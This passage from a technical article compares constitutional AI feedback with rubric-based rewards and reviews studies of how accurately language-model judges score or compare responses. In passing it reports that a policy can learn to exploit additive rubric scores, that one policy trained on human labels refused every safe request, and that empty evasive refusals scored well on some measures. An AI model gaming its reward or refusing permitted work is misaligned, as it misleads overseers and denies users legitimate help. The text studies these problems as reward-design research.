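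The argument applies to Zhang's replication, in which a small model rewrote its own responses and the much stronger GPT-4o judged the comparisons. Fine-tuning the small model on refusals written by GPT-4o might have worked just as well.

The stronger-judge explanation applies less well to the original RL-CAI. In the version with a reasoning judge, the same kind of helpful RLHF model wrote the rewrites and judged the comparisons, yet RL-CAI was significantly more harmless than SL-CAI. Several differences between the experiments might account for this. Anthropic measured harmlessness, kept human labels for helpfulness, and used reinforcement learning, in which the policy can find better answers than those in the comparison data and learn to repeat them. Sharma and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect AI feedback to work better when the responses are varied enough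 and the labels are good.

*Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) describes an outside experiment that kept reinforcement learning. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 judge first answers the user's request. It then criticises the candidate responses using its own answer as a reference, and chooses between them according to a general principle such as "best for humanity". The researchers report significant gains on benchmarks for policies trained on the judge's choices. This suggests that a fairly small judge can supply useful comparisons, although the experiment modified the usual procedure by adding the reference answer.

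A replication that used a different judge could train on different labels, even if it copied every other step. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that votes based on written principles agreed 73% of the time between different models and 81% within the same model. The way of combining the principles also mattered, since a language-model judge and a majority vote agreed on only 73% of choices when the principles were held fixed. Two developers who publish the same constitution could therefore train policies that behave differently, so a replication needs to specify the principles, the judge and how the judge applies the principles.

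## How does pointwise rubric grading produce a reward?

Rubric grading leaves less to the judge's interpretation than a constitution does, because developers list in advance what a response should contain and how much each item counts. A formula turns the judge's marks into a reward, without a second response for comparison or a preference model.

### Grading the two wifi responses

Suppose the developers write three criteria for the wifi request. For each criterion, the judge reads the request and one response, then gives a 1 if the response meets the criterion and a 0 if it doesn't.

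| Criterion | Weight | Bare refusal | Fuller answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no help with breaking in | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Says why breaking in is wrong | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Offers a lawful alternative | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.5** | **1.0** |

The score is the weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight:

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

The bare refusal scores (5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.5. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores between 0 and 1, so the maximum reward is the same for a prompt with 20 criteria as for one with three. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this explicit aggregation.

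*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics back to educational testing and calls yes-or-no items like these atomic. Other rubrics allow partial credit. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to do research and write up the results, the judge rates the response from 0 to 2 on one criterion, and the program halves the rating. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives 0, 0.5 or 1, and passes some items to a tool that scores them instead.

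Developers can also use the judge's probabilities, as they do for soft labels. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this with the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that probabilities can distort the weights even when the judge is right about every criterion. Suppose the judge's probability of "Yes" rises from 0.05 to 0.95 when a response meets one criterion, but only from 0.40 to 0.70 when it meets another. Even if the two criteria have equal weights, meeting the first adds three times as much to the score.

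Some criteria describe faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives these negative weights, divides the weighted total by the sum of the positive weights only, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues instead reword each fault as a criterion that rewards avoiding it, with a positive weight. If the wifi rubric also had a criterion with weight 2 about insulting the user, a refusal that explained itself but insulted the user would score 0.60 under the first method and 0.67 under the second. The bare refusal would score 0.50 under the first and 0.58 under the second.

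### Different responses, same score

The formula can give the same score to responses of very different quality. Suppose response D tells the user how to break into the network, then warns that this is illegal and suggests asking for a guest password. It fails the most important criterion and meets the other two, so it scores (0 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5, the same as the bare refusal.

Adding up points lets a response make up for failing some criteria by meeting others. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, list this as a weakness and instead treat the whole pattern of marks as evidence of the response's quality. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the same weakness and notes that a policy can learn to exploit it.

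A heavier weight on the first criterion would separate the two responses' scores but still give D some reward. With a weight of 15, the refusal scores 0.75 and D scores 0.25. Developers can also group criteria so that several must be met before any counts. If the explanation and the alternative earned points only in a response that gives no help with breaking in, D would score 0.

### Letting the judge give one overall score

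The developers could instead show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. The judge weighs the criteria itself, using labels such as "Essential" and "Optional" rather than a formula, so it could give D a rating of 1 because the break-in instructions outweigh everything else. It could also weigh the criteria badly, and the rating alone wouldn't show which criterion was responsible.

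A judge can give one overall rating in a single request or mark each criterion in a separate request. *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models for open-ended writing, combines the two approaches by having the judge read the full rubric and score every item in one request. The program then adds up the scores and divides by the maximum possible total.

It is unclear how much the weights matter. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's marks fixed and changed only how they were weighted and combined. None of the more elaborate methods gave a consistent improvement. However, the experiment tested rubrics for evaluation, and a policy in training has more opportunity to find responses that a poor formula scores too highly.

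### From scores to advantages

Much of the recent work on rubric rewards uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Lambert traces to a DeepSeek paper on mathematical reasoning. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm then converts each score into an advantage, which measures how far the response stands above or below its group:

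advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the whole response, including any sentences that added nothing to the score.

Suppose the group contains the two wifi responses, D, and a response E that only gives break-in instructions.

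| Response | Rubric score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller answer | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| Bare refusal | 0.5 | 0 |
| D: break-in instructions, a warning and an alternative | 0.5 | 0 |
| E: break-in instructions only | 0.0 | −1.41 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the best response, which is 0.5 above the mean, gets 0.5 / 0.354 = 1.41. This follows the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) of averaging the squared deviations over all the responses, here four. Dividing by three instead would give ±1.22, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this choice. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would give ±0.5.

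D's advantage is zero, so this group does not directly push the policy away from answers that explain how to break in but also include a warning and an alternative.

The absolute level of the scores does not affect the advantages. Scores of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.0 would produce the same advantages as the scores in the table. The two ways of handling faults give scores that differ only by a shift and a rescaling, so they also produce the same advantages unless the limits at 0 and 1 change a score.

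Now suppose all four responses help with the break-in, and they score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.0 depending on whether they add a warning or an alternative. The advantages are +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. The best of these harmful answers is reinforced almost as strongly as the fuller answer was in the first group. A rubric score of 0.5 means that the response met criteria worth half the total weight, but GRPO uses only how that score compares with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. It therefore uses rubric scores in much the same way as preference-model scores.

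Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences, which Lambert describes as one of GRPO's biases. If three responses score 1.0 and the fourth scores 0.9, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, a stronger penalty than E received for a score of zero. *Writer-R1* assigns 0.4 when a scoring call fails, so if the other responses in the group scored lower, the ungraded response would get a positive advantage and training would reinforce it.

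If all the responses in a group get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate how often this happens with a pass-or-fail reward. If each response passes with probability p, a group of G responses will all pass or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and eight responses, that is 43%. A rubric can give different scores to responses that would all fail a single test.

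Bansal and colleagues compared pass-or-fail and graded rewards at the investment firm Vanguard, using a model that rewrites search queries. Only 6.5% of groups had any variation in their scores with the pass-or-fail reward, compared with 44% with the graded reward. The graded reward also included a measure of how well each query retrieved the right documents, so the difference can't be attributed to the rubric alone.

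### Sparrow's rules

Developers combined lists of specific rules with reinforcement learning before GRPO existed. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. People tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule, then marked whether it had. The researchers trained a model on these marks to estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a conversation.

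During reinforcement learning, the chatbot Sparrow's reward was the average of its scores for all the rules plus a preference-model score, with the two put on a common scale before they were added. Training on preferences alone made people like the responses more, but it also made the chatbot break more rules. Adding the rule score and adversarial conversations to the training reduced the violations. The final version of Sparrow, which also chose the best of several candidate responses before replying, broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations where people tried to make it do so.

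A plain average lets good behaviour on most rules hide a serious failure on one. If a response has a 0.01 probability of following one rule and certainly follows the other 22, its average is 0.96. To choose among Sparrow's candidate responses, the researchers instead used the geometric mean, which multiplies the 23 scores and takes the 23rd root. This gives 0.82, which penalises the failure much more clearly.

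### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used a language model to grade responses, instead of human raters as in Sparrow. They argue that a principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge too much discretion for a deployed product, where developers need to specify which requests to refuse and in what style.

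The method breaks the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements about one response, for example that it contains a short apology, or that it criticises the user. The developers' policy assigns each type of request a short refusal, a sympathetic refusal or full compliance, and this determines whether each statement counts for or against the response. The grader's probabilities of "yes" and "no" are used as marks. The reward is the weighted sum of these marks and a few summary features, plus the score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness.

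The researchers fitted the weights instead of choosing them by hand. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four responses of different quality, such as an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and a harmful answer. The written rules ranked these responses, and the fitting procedure adjusted the weights until the better response in each pair scored at least one point higher where possible. The fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop because there were only about 20 weights. This pointwise reward therefore also depends on comparisons, but ones ranked by the rules.

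People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. In a blind evaluation, members of the research team checked the finished policies' answers:

| Safety training added to the helpfulness training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human comparison labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

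Mu and colleagues emphasise a combined measure that weights the two columns equally, on which Rule-Based Rewards score 97.1 and the human labels 91.7. A developer mainly worried about unsafe answers might still choose the policy trained on human labels, because it produced none in this evaluation.

A preference model can fail to learn that a behaviour is bad if its training data contains too few examples. When the researchers first trained on the human labels, only a third of the safe prompts had an unnecessary refusal among the low-rated responses, so the preference model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The resulting policy refused every safe request in the test set. The researchers had to add refusals to the data by hand to get a usable baseline. Direct grading penalises an unnecessary refusal as soon as the policy writes one, even if nothing like it appears in earlier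 data.

Pointwise rubric grading depends on a capable grader. OpenAI's largest grader marked 93.6% of the statements correctly, but the smallest marked only 43.8% correctly. Mu and colleagues also expect the method to be harder to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay, where the qualities that matter are hard to state as explicit rules. They suggest having the preference model judge those qualities.

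### HealthBench and Rubrics as Rewards

Rule-Based Rewards use the same statements for every request of a given type. HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical advice, has separate criteria for each conversation. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench's developers worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries to produce 5,000 conversations. Gunjal and colleagues put the number of criteria at 48,000, or almost ten per conversation.

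Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used this kind of rubric as a training reward rather than a test. They collected about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, guided by a reference answer for each prompt. The instructions asked for 7 to 20 criteria, but the rubrics averaged 7.5.

One medical prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric's essential criteria include a clear recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents, and its important criteria include an explanation that doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first, to avoid complications. A response with correct arithmetic can therefore still lose points for recommending the full dose.

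The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It wrote 16 responses to each prompt, the judge GPT-4o-mini scored them, and GRPO updated the policy. The researchers compared several rewards:

- **Direct rating:** the judge rates the response from 1 to 10 without a rubric.
- **Reference rating:** the judge gives the same kind of rating after comparing the response with the reference answer.
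- **Fixed rubric:** every prompt has the same four equally weighted criteria, which cover correctness, completeness, concision and practical usefulness.
- **Explicit aggregation:** each prompt has its own rubric, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls.
- **Implicit aggregation:** the judge reads the prompt's own rubric and gives one overall rating.

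Implicit aggregation did best overall, improving on direct rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a 31% improvement raises a score of 24% to about 31%. The fixed rubric did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, because its general criteria missed what particular questions required.

A smaller experiment, with about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, helps explain where the gains come from. All three rubric versions used implicit aggregation.

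| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Reference rating | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points over direct rating, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2, so most of the advantage doesn't seem to require a rubric. Rubrics written without reference answers also helped, but they were no better than rating with a reference answer. The paper claims that even its weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" rating with a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points.

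A strong model could pass some of its knowledge to the judge by writing the rubric. That probably isn't the main explanation, because rubrics from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the same size as the policy, still led to a score of 31.9% in a similar experiment.

The weights made little difference here too. Removing the importance labels gave 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics, while keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls did not change the result. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write poor pitfall criteria because they struggle to predict which mistakes a policy will make. Inconsistent wording could also cause scoring errors. One published science pitfall says that the answer must not make a certain mistake, but a medical one reads "Does not mention the risks", so a response meets it by leaving the risks out. The researchers say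 they phrase pitfalls positively for scoring, and other developers would need to check the phrasing before adding up the marks.

The main weakness of the HealthBench results is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the test. A policy that had only learned what this judge scores highly would do well in training and on the test. The GPQA-Diamond result is better evidence of a real improvement because its questions have known answers, but the gain there was much smaller.

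### Who writes the rubrics, and what they cost

Experts can write rubrics themselves. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses expert rubrics with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt and argues that experts can do more than write criteria. They can also grade a leading model's answers, then rewrite the prompt until it is neither too easy nor too hard. This suits GRPO, because a group of answers with equal scores provides no training signal. The evidence that expert rubrics beat model-written ones is weak. That paper's comparison used different base models and training methods, and in the HealthBench experiment, physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from reference answers. However, an expert or a stronger model has to produce those reference answers.

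In constitutional AI, the judge makes all its comparisons before reinforcement learning begins, whereas a rubric judge has to grade each new response during training. With 16 responses per prompt and 7.5 criteria per response, one pass through 20,000 prompts takes 2.4 million requests if the judge marks each criterion separately, or 320,000 if it gives each response one overall rating.

Even so, a small training run can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports about $12 in judge fees for 50 training steps on four-fifths of a set of 402 prompts. The $12 doesn't include the time of the experts who curated the criteria. If writing each rubric took 15 minutes, 402 of them would take about 100 hours, so the experts could easily cost far more than the judge.

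Xie and colleagues reduced judging time by using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to predict GPT-4o's marks from the small model's internal activity. A policy trained on this judge's scores reached a rubric score of 0.643 on science questions, compared with 0.594 for a policy trained with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge. The larger judge took 10.7 times as long to do the judging.

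### One rubric for all prompts, or one for each

A fixed rubric takes much less work to write, and developers can check it as carefully as they would a constitution. Whether it works seems to depend on how similar the prompts are. The four general criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* had to cover everything from drug doses to diagnosis. Vanguard's model only rewrote search queries, so Bansal and colleagues could use one set of four criteria for every prompt.

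Experts graded how well the rewritten queries had worked in about 100 examples and explained each grade. The researchers turned these explanations into the judge's criteria, such as keeping the user's intent and naming the right entities. Before training, they checked the judge's scores against expert grades they had held back. Few developers could do this check for thousands of separate rubrics.

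The wifi rubric falls in between. Its first two criteria would suit almost any request for help with a crime if the developers replaced "breaking in" with a general phrase. The third is harder to reuse, because a judge needs to know what a lawful alternative would be for each request. A rubric for this prompt could name the guest password as the lawful alternative, but a response that suggested a phone hotspot might then get no credit.

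## What does each format measure, and which do judges apply more reliably?

Constitutional AI and rubric grading differ in four ways at once, so a gap between their results doesn't show which difference caused it.

### Four differences

The judge may see two responses or one. It may apply a general principle or criteria written for the prompt. It may give one overall verdict or a mark for each criterion. Developers may train a preference model on the judge's labels or use its scores directly as rewards.

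| | Constitutional AI | Rubric rewards | Plain 1–10 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses the judge sees | Two | One | One |
| Standard | A general principle | Criteria for the prompt | A general instruction |
| Verdict | One overall choice | One mark per criterion | One overall rating |
| Route to the reward | Through a preference model | Direct | Direct |

Lee and colleagues used the plain rating when they tried working without a preference model. The judge assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the rating is the average of the scores weighted by those probabilities. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the rating is 7.1. The researchers rescaled the rating to between −1 and 1 and used it as the reward.

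A plain rating resembles rubric grading in two rows of the table and constitutional AI in the other two. Evidence that comparisons beat plain ratings therefore does not by itself show that they beat rubrics, and most of the direct tests use plain ratings.

Other methods also mix the two formats. Lee and colleagues' detailed prompt for summaries includes a short list of qualities for the judge to use in a comparison. With implicit aggregation in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge sees a full rubric but gives only one rating. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that reads a group of responses and one written principle, such as a preference for clear and concise language. The judge scores each response and ranks the group in a single pass, so general principles don't require pairwise judging.

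### Relative and absolute measurement

Two rubric scores imply a preference. The fuller answer to the wifi request scored 1.0 and the bare refusal 0.5, so the fuller answer wins. The scores can't be recovered from the preference, because the fuller answer would also win with scores of 1.0 and 0.9, or 0.2 and 0.1.

A preference also can't show that both responses are bad. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user asked how to drug someone and both responses gave information. Xie and colleagues point out that a comparison reduces all the criteria to a single choice, so developers can't tell which parts of a response were right or wrong.

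The preference model learns only score differences, so it can't restore what the labels leave out. To predict absolute ratings, developers have to collect ratings and train a model on them, for instance by minimising the squared error, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

Soft labels record how sure the judge is that one response is better, not how much better it is. A judge might be 98% sure which of two answers is better when they differ only by a spelling mistake, but only 75% sure which of two long medical answers is safer, even if the worse one could kill the patient. The Bradley-Terry rule would still give the spelling pair the larger score gap, 3.89 points against 1.10.

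Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, illustrates the problem with two actions. One always earns 0 points. The other earns 1 point 90% of the time and loses 20 points otherwise. The risky action wins 90% of comparisons, although its average is −1.1 points. A style of answer that is slightly nicer on most prompts and disastrous on a few would do well in comparisons for the same reason.

Scores show how much better one response is than another, if the judge uses the scale sensibly. When Yu and colleagues trained their judge, they penalised it more for swapping responses rated 5 and 2 than for swapping responses rated 2 and 1. They could not have known from a ranking alone that the first mistake was worse.

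Rubric scores are absolute only in a limited sense, because a mediocre answer can score 0.9 on an easy rubric. Scores on two different prompts are comparable only if their rubrics are about equally demanding.

Rubrics also miss whatever their writers didn't think of. Suppose two responses to the wifi request both decline, explain the objection and suggest asking for a guest password, but one takes three sentences and the other scolds the user for six paragraphs. Both score 1.0. A judge asked which response is better can choose the short one, although no criterion mentions scolding. A judge comparing responses could also easily distinguish between the two that tied under the same rubric, the bare refusal and the break-in instructions that came with a warning and an alternative.

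This is the best argument for overall comparisons, and it applies most to qualities such as tone that are hard to list in advance. But a judge giving an overall verdict can also respond to things that nobody wanted it to consider, and you can't tell from the label that it did.

### When both responses are harmless

Lee and colleagues had people rate harmlessness one response at a time because many responses were equally safe, and their results suggest how often that happens. The policy trained on AI labels gave harmless responses 88% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels did so 76% of the time. If they answered the same prompts, both responses were harmless for between 64% and 76% of the prompts. A person forced to pick the more harmless response in those cases would have to guess or use some other standard.

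Kundu and colleagues measured the harmlessness of their three policies in two ways and got different rankings. In crowdworkers' comparisons, the standard constitutional AI policy came out slightly ahead of the one trained on humanity and helpfulness labels, while the humanity-only policy matched the standard one at 250 steps and then fell behind.

The other measure was the absolute harmfulness score from 0 to 4 that Bai and colleagues had used. On this scale, the humanity-only policy was the least harmful of the three and the standard policy the most.

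The researchers attribute the disagreement to evasiveness, which they had told the crowdworkers to penalise when both options were harmless. The absolute score doesn't penalise evasiveness, so an empty refusal scores well.

The instructions changed along with the format, so this isn't a clean test of comparison against scoring. But the comparison format did create the need for the extra instruction, because two harmless responses can both score 0 for harm, while a judge comparing them needs some reason to choose one. Developers need the absolute measure to know how often a policy causes harm, but can use the comparison to learn which policy handles harmful requests better. A rubric with separate criteria for harm and evasion would provide both kinds of information.

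### Judges that compared more accurately

Yu tested two of Google's Gemini 3.5 models as judges in three formats. The models assessed text descriptions of what a simulated lunar lander did from a given moment onwards, where the stated goal was to come to rest on the landing pad. The 2,046 descriptions were in 279 groups, which gave 6,792 pairs. The models scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked each group, or compared two descriptions at a time. The direct comparisons covered only 823 of the pairs. The simulator's own reward determined the correct answer for each pair, and a tie counted as half right.

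| Format | Flash-Lite | Flash (the stronger judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Score each description | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Rank the group | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Compare two descriptions | 65.2% | 66.0% |

Both judges were more accurate when they ranked descriptions against each other than when they scored them. The stronger judge ranked more accurately than the weaker one but scored less accurately, because it gave many descriptions the same score. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs were tied. Its rankings almost never contained ties.

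Most of the deficit seems to come from those ties. If half the pairs are tied and count as half right, a total of 55.3% means the stronger judge was right on about 61% of the rest, which is much closer to the 65.7% it achieved by ranking. When the true difference was very small, judges were close to guessing in every format.

The figures in the table, low even at their best, understate the judges' accuracy. In many flights that ran out of time, the lander was already standing still on both legs, but the simulator didn't award its landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't mention that condition. When one lander had crashed and the other hadn't, both judges ranked them correctly every time.

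A larger test on ordinary chatbot answers found a bigger advantage. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses, once by scoring each response from 0 to 100 and once by comparing the two, with ties allowed. Landesberg checked the judgments against stored quality labels, which are only approximate.

| Measure | Scoring | Comparing |
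|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy on pairs without a tie | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with ties counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the scale's 101 points. It gave tied scores to 3,662 pairs in which the reference labels favoured one response, but when asked to compare those responses directly, it picked the favoured one 78.5% of the time. As in the lander test, ties account for most of the gap, which shrinks from 20 points to 6 when tied pairs are left out.

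Landesberg also shows that a common check on scoring, the correlation between a judge's scores and reference labels across all responses, can mislead. Across 5,000 prompts with four responses each, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. About three-quarters of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts, so much of the apparent agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers. That doesn't help anyone pick the best answer to a given prompt, nor does it help training that uses only the differences between responses to the same prompt.

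*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier study in which comparisons were also more accurate than direct ratings. Language models estimated the difficulty of 658 reading-comprehension questions, and the rank correlation with actual difficulty was 0.404 for comparisons and 0.183 for direct ratings.

### Judges that comparisons misled

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) made the opposite recommendation. They tested whether an irrelevant feature could sway a judge, using four open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

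One experiment used pairs of responses from MT-Bench and recorded which response each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts, and the judges evaluated the pair again. The preference flipped about 35% of the time when judges compared the two responses and about 9% when they scored each one from 1 to 7. The larger judges were no more resistant to these changes than the smaller ones.

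A flip isn't necessarily an error, because MT-Bench questions are open-ended and some readers may prefer the new wording. In another experiment, the researchers wrote prompts with three formatting instructions each, such as the number of paragraphs, and told the judges to assess only the formatting. They used a program to check whether a response followed the instructions, which gave them a firmer standard.

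When both responses followed every instruction, the correct verdict was a tie. Judges reached a tie 85% to 93% of the time when scoring the responses, but only 2% to 7% of the time when comparing them, even though they could have declared one. The researchers then took responses that broke some of the instructions and made them sound more assertive. This made comparisons much less accurate, especially when a response broke only one or two instructions, but hardly changed the accuracy of scoring.

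Yagubyan (2026) found a related problem in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. Two small OpenAI models judged pairs of good responses to 29 tasks, repeating each judgement 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's comparisons differed from its majority verdict, while its average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate a weak or non-existent difference. However, the responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room on the scale to show a difference. Without an independent measure of quality, the study can't establish whether the scores or the comparisons were more accurate.

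### Why the results differ

Comparisons are more sensitive than scores to small differences, which is useful only when the differences matter. Suppose a judge would give two responses 7.2 and 7.4 on a fine scale. If it has to use whole numbers, both get 7, but if it has to choose, it picks the second. That choice is useful if the second response has better content, but if it only has a more confident tone, the tie was correct.

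The tests differ in how often a tie was the right answer. Yu and Landesberg mostly used responses that differed according to their reference measures, so ties lowered accuracy. Tripathi and colleagues made responses that were equal on the stated criterion, so each tie was correct. A method that produced many ties would score badly in the first kind of test and well in the second, even if its judge behaved the same way in both.

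But rounding can't explain every result. When Tripathi and colleagues made faulty responses more assertive, judges identified the better response more reliably by scoring than by comparing. The researchers argue that seeing two responses together amplifies differences in tone and style. That is plausible, but their judges were fairly old open models that answered without reasoning first. Neither the GPT-5 test nor the Gemini test used misleading rewrites, so they don't show whether newer judges have the same weakness.

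How developers use the scores also matters. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparisons had an advantage because of where the scores fell on the scale, not because they put papers in a better order. The advantage disappeared after recalibration. Recalibration can help with decisions such as which papers to accept, where the threshold may be in the wrong place, but it can't separate two responses with the same score. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges' scores with a rule that preserved their order, the overall correlation improved but the choice of the best response didn't.

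For constitutional AI, the danger is greatest when both responses are about equally harmless and the judge chooses between them on style. Soft labels offer some protection because an uncertain judge can give a probability near 0.5. This depends on good calibration. Landesberg found an average calibration error of 0.27 for probabilities read from the judge's tokens and 0.12 for probabilities the judge wrote out when prompted. Soft labels also don't help when the judge gives a high probability to the wrong response, as it may if it consistently favors an assertive tone.

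### How accurately judges apply rubrics

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues that awarding points against defined criteria is a different task from comparing answers or rating their general quality. The order of two responses can't bias a rubric judge that sees only one. The judge might still favour long responses or ones that resemble its own writing, but specific criteria leave less room for such preferences.

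Rubrics don't guarantee accurate marks. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 224 real answers to high-school mathematics exams. Each model received the problem, a reference solution and a rubric that assigned points to the steps, and it reasoned before giving a total. The models also graded 224 answers that other language models had written in the style of students.

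| Judge | Exact score, real students | Off by 2 or more points, real students | Exact score, model-written answers | Off by 2 or more points, model-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

An unclear rubric can't explain most of these errors. When a second person graded 50 of the students' answers with the same rubric, the two human scores matched exactly 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more. Of the 64 large Gemini errors the researchers examined, 26 came from misjudging how serious a mistake was, often by giving partial credit for steps that followed from a wrong calculation. Another 20 came from being too lenient about gaps in the logic.

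The results for model-written answers are noticeably better, and they are more relevant to training because a policy is also a language model. Errors in the total may also matter less for training than for an exam. A judge that gives every response to a prompt one extra point still ranks them correctly. Mao and colleagues didn't test how well their judges ranked answers to the same problem.

Marking one criterion at a time is a narrower task than adding up points for a whole proof. To check GPT-4o's marks, Xie and colleagues graded 100 responses by hand on six criteria each. They agreed with 90.9% of the marks after weighting the criteria by importance. They then used the total scores to pick the better response in each of 50 pairs, and agreed with GPT-4o on 48.

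The preferences can be more reliable than the marks because one wrong mark often leaves the order unchanged. If a judge wrongly decided that the fuller wifi answer offered no lawful alternative, its score would fall from 1.0 to 0.8, still well above the bare refusal's 0.5. The 48 out of 50 figure may overstate the judge's reliability, since the dataset included responses written to earn full marks or very low ones. Most disagreements were about more subjective criteria, such as completeness and clarity.

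Smaller judges were less reliable, but their reliability depended heavily on how the researchers read their verdicts. The researchers tried three ways of reading verdicts on science questions and compared the results with GPT-4o's marks. The figures are macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to accuracy on criteria that a response met and criteria it didn't. A perfect score is 1.

| Judge size | Written verdict | Probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | Classifier reading internal activity |
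|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on GPT-4o's marks, which were also the standard in the test. Even so, a small model's internal activity can contain much more information about a response than its written verdict does. A developer who tested only the written verdicts might reject a judge that would work well with another method.

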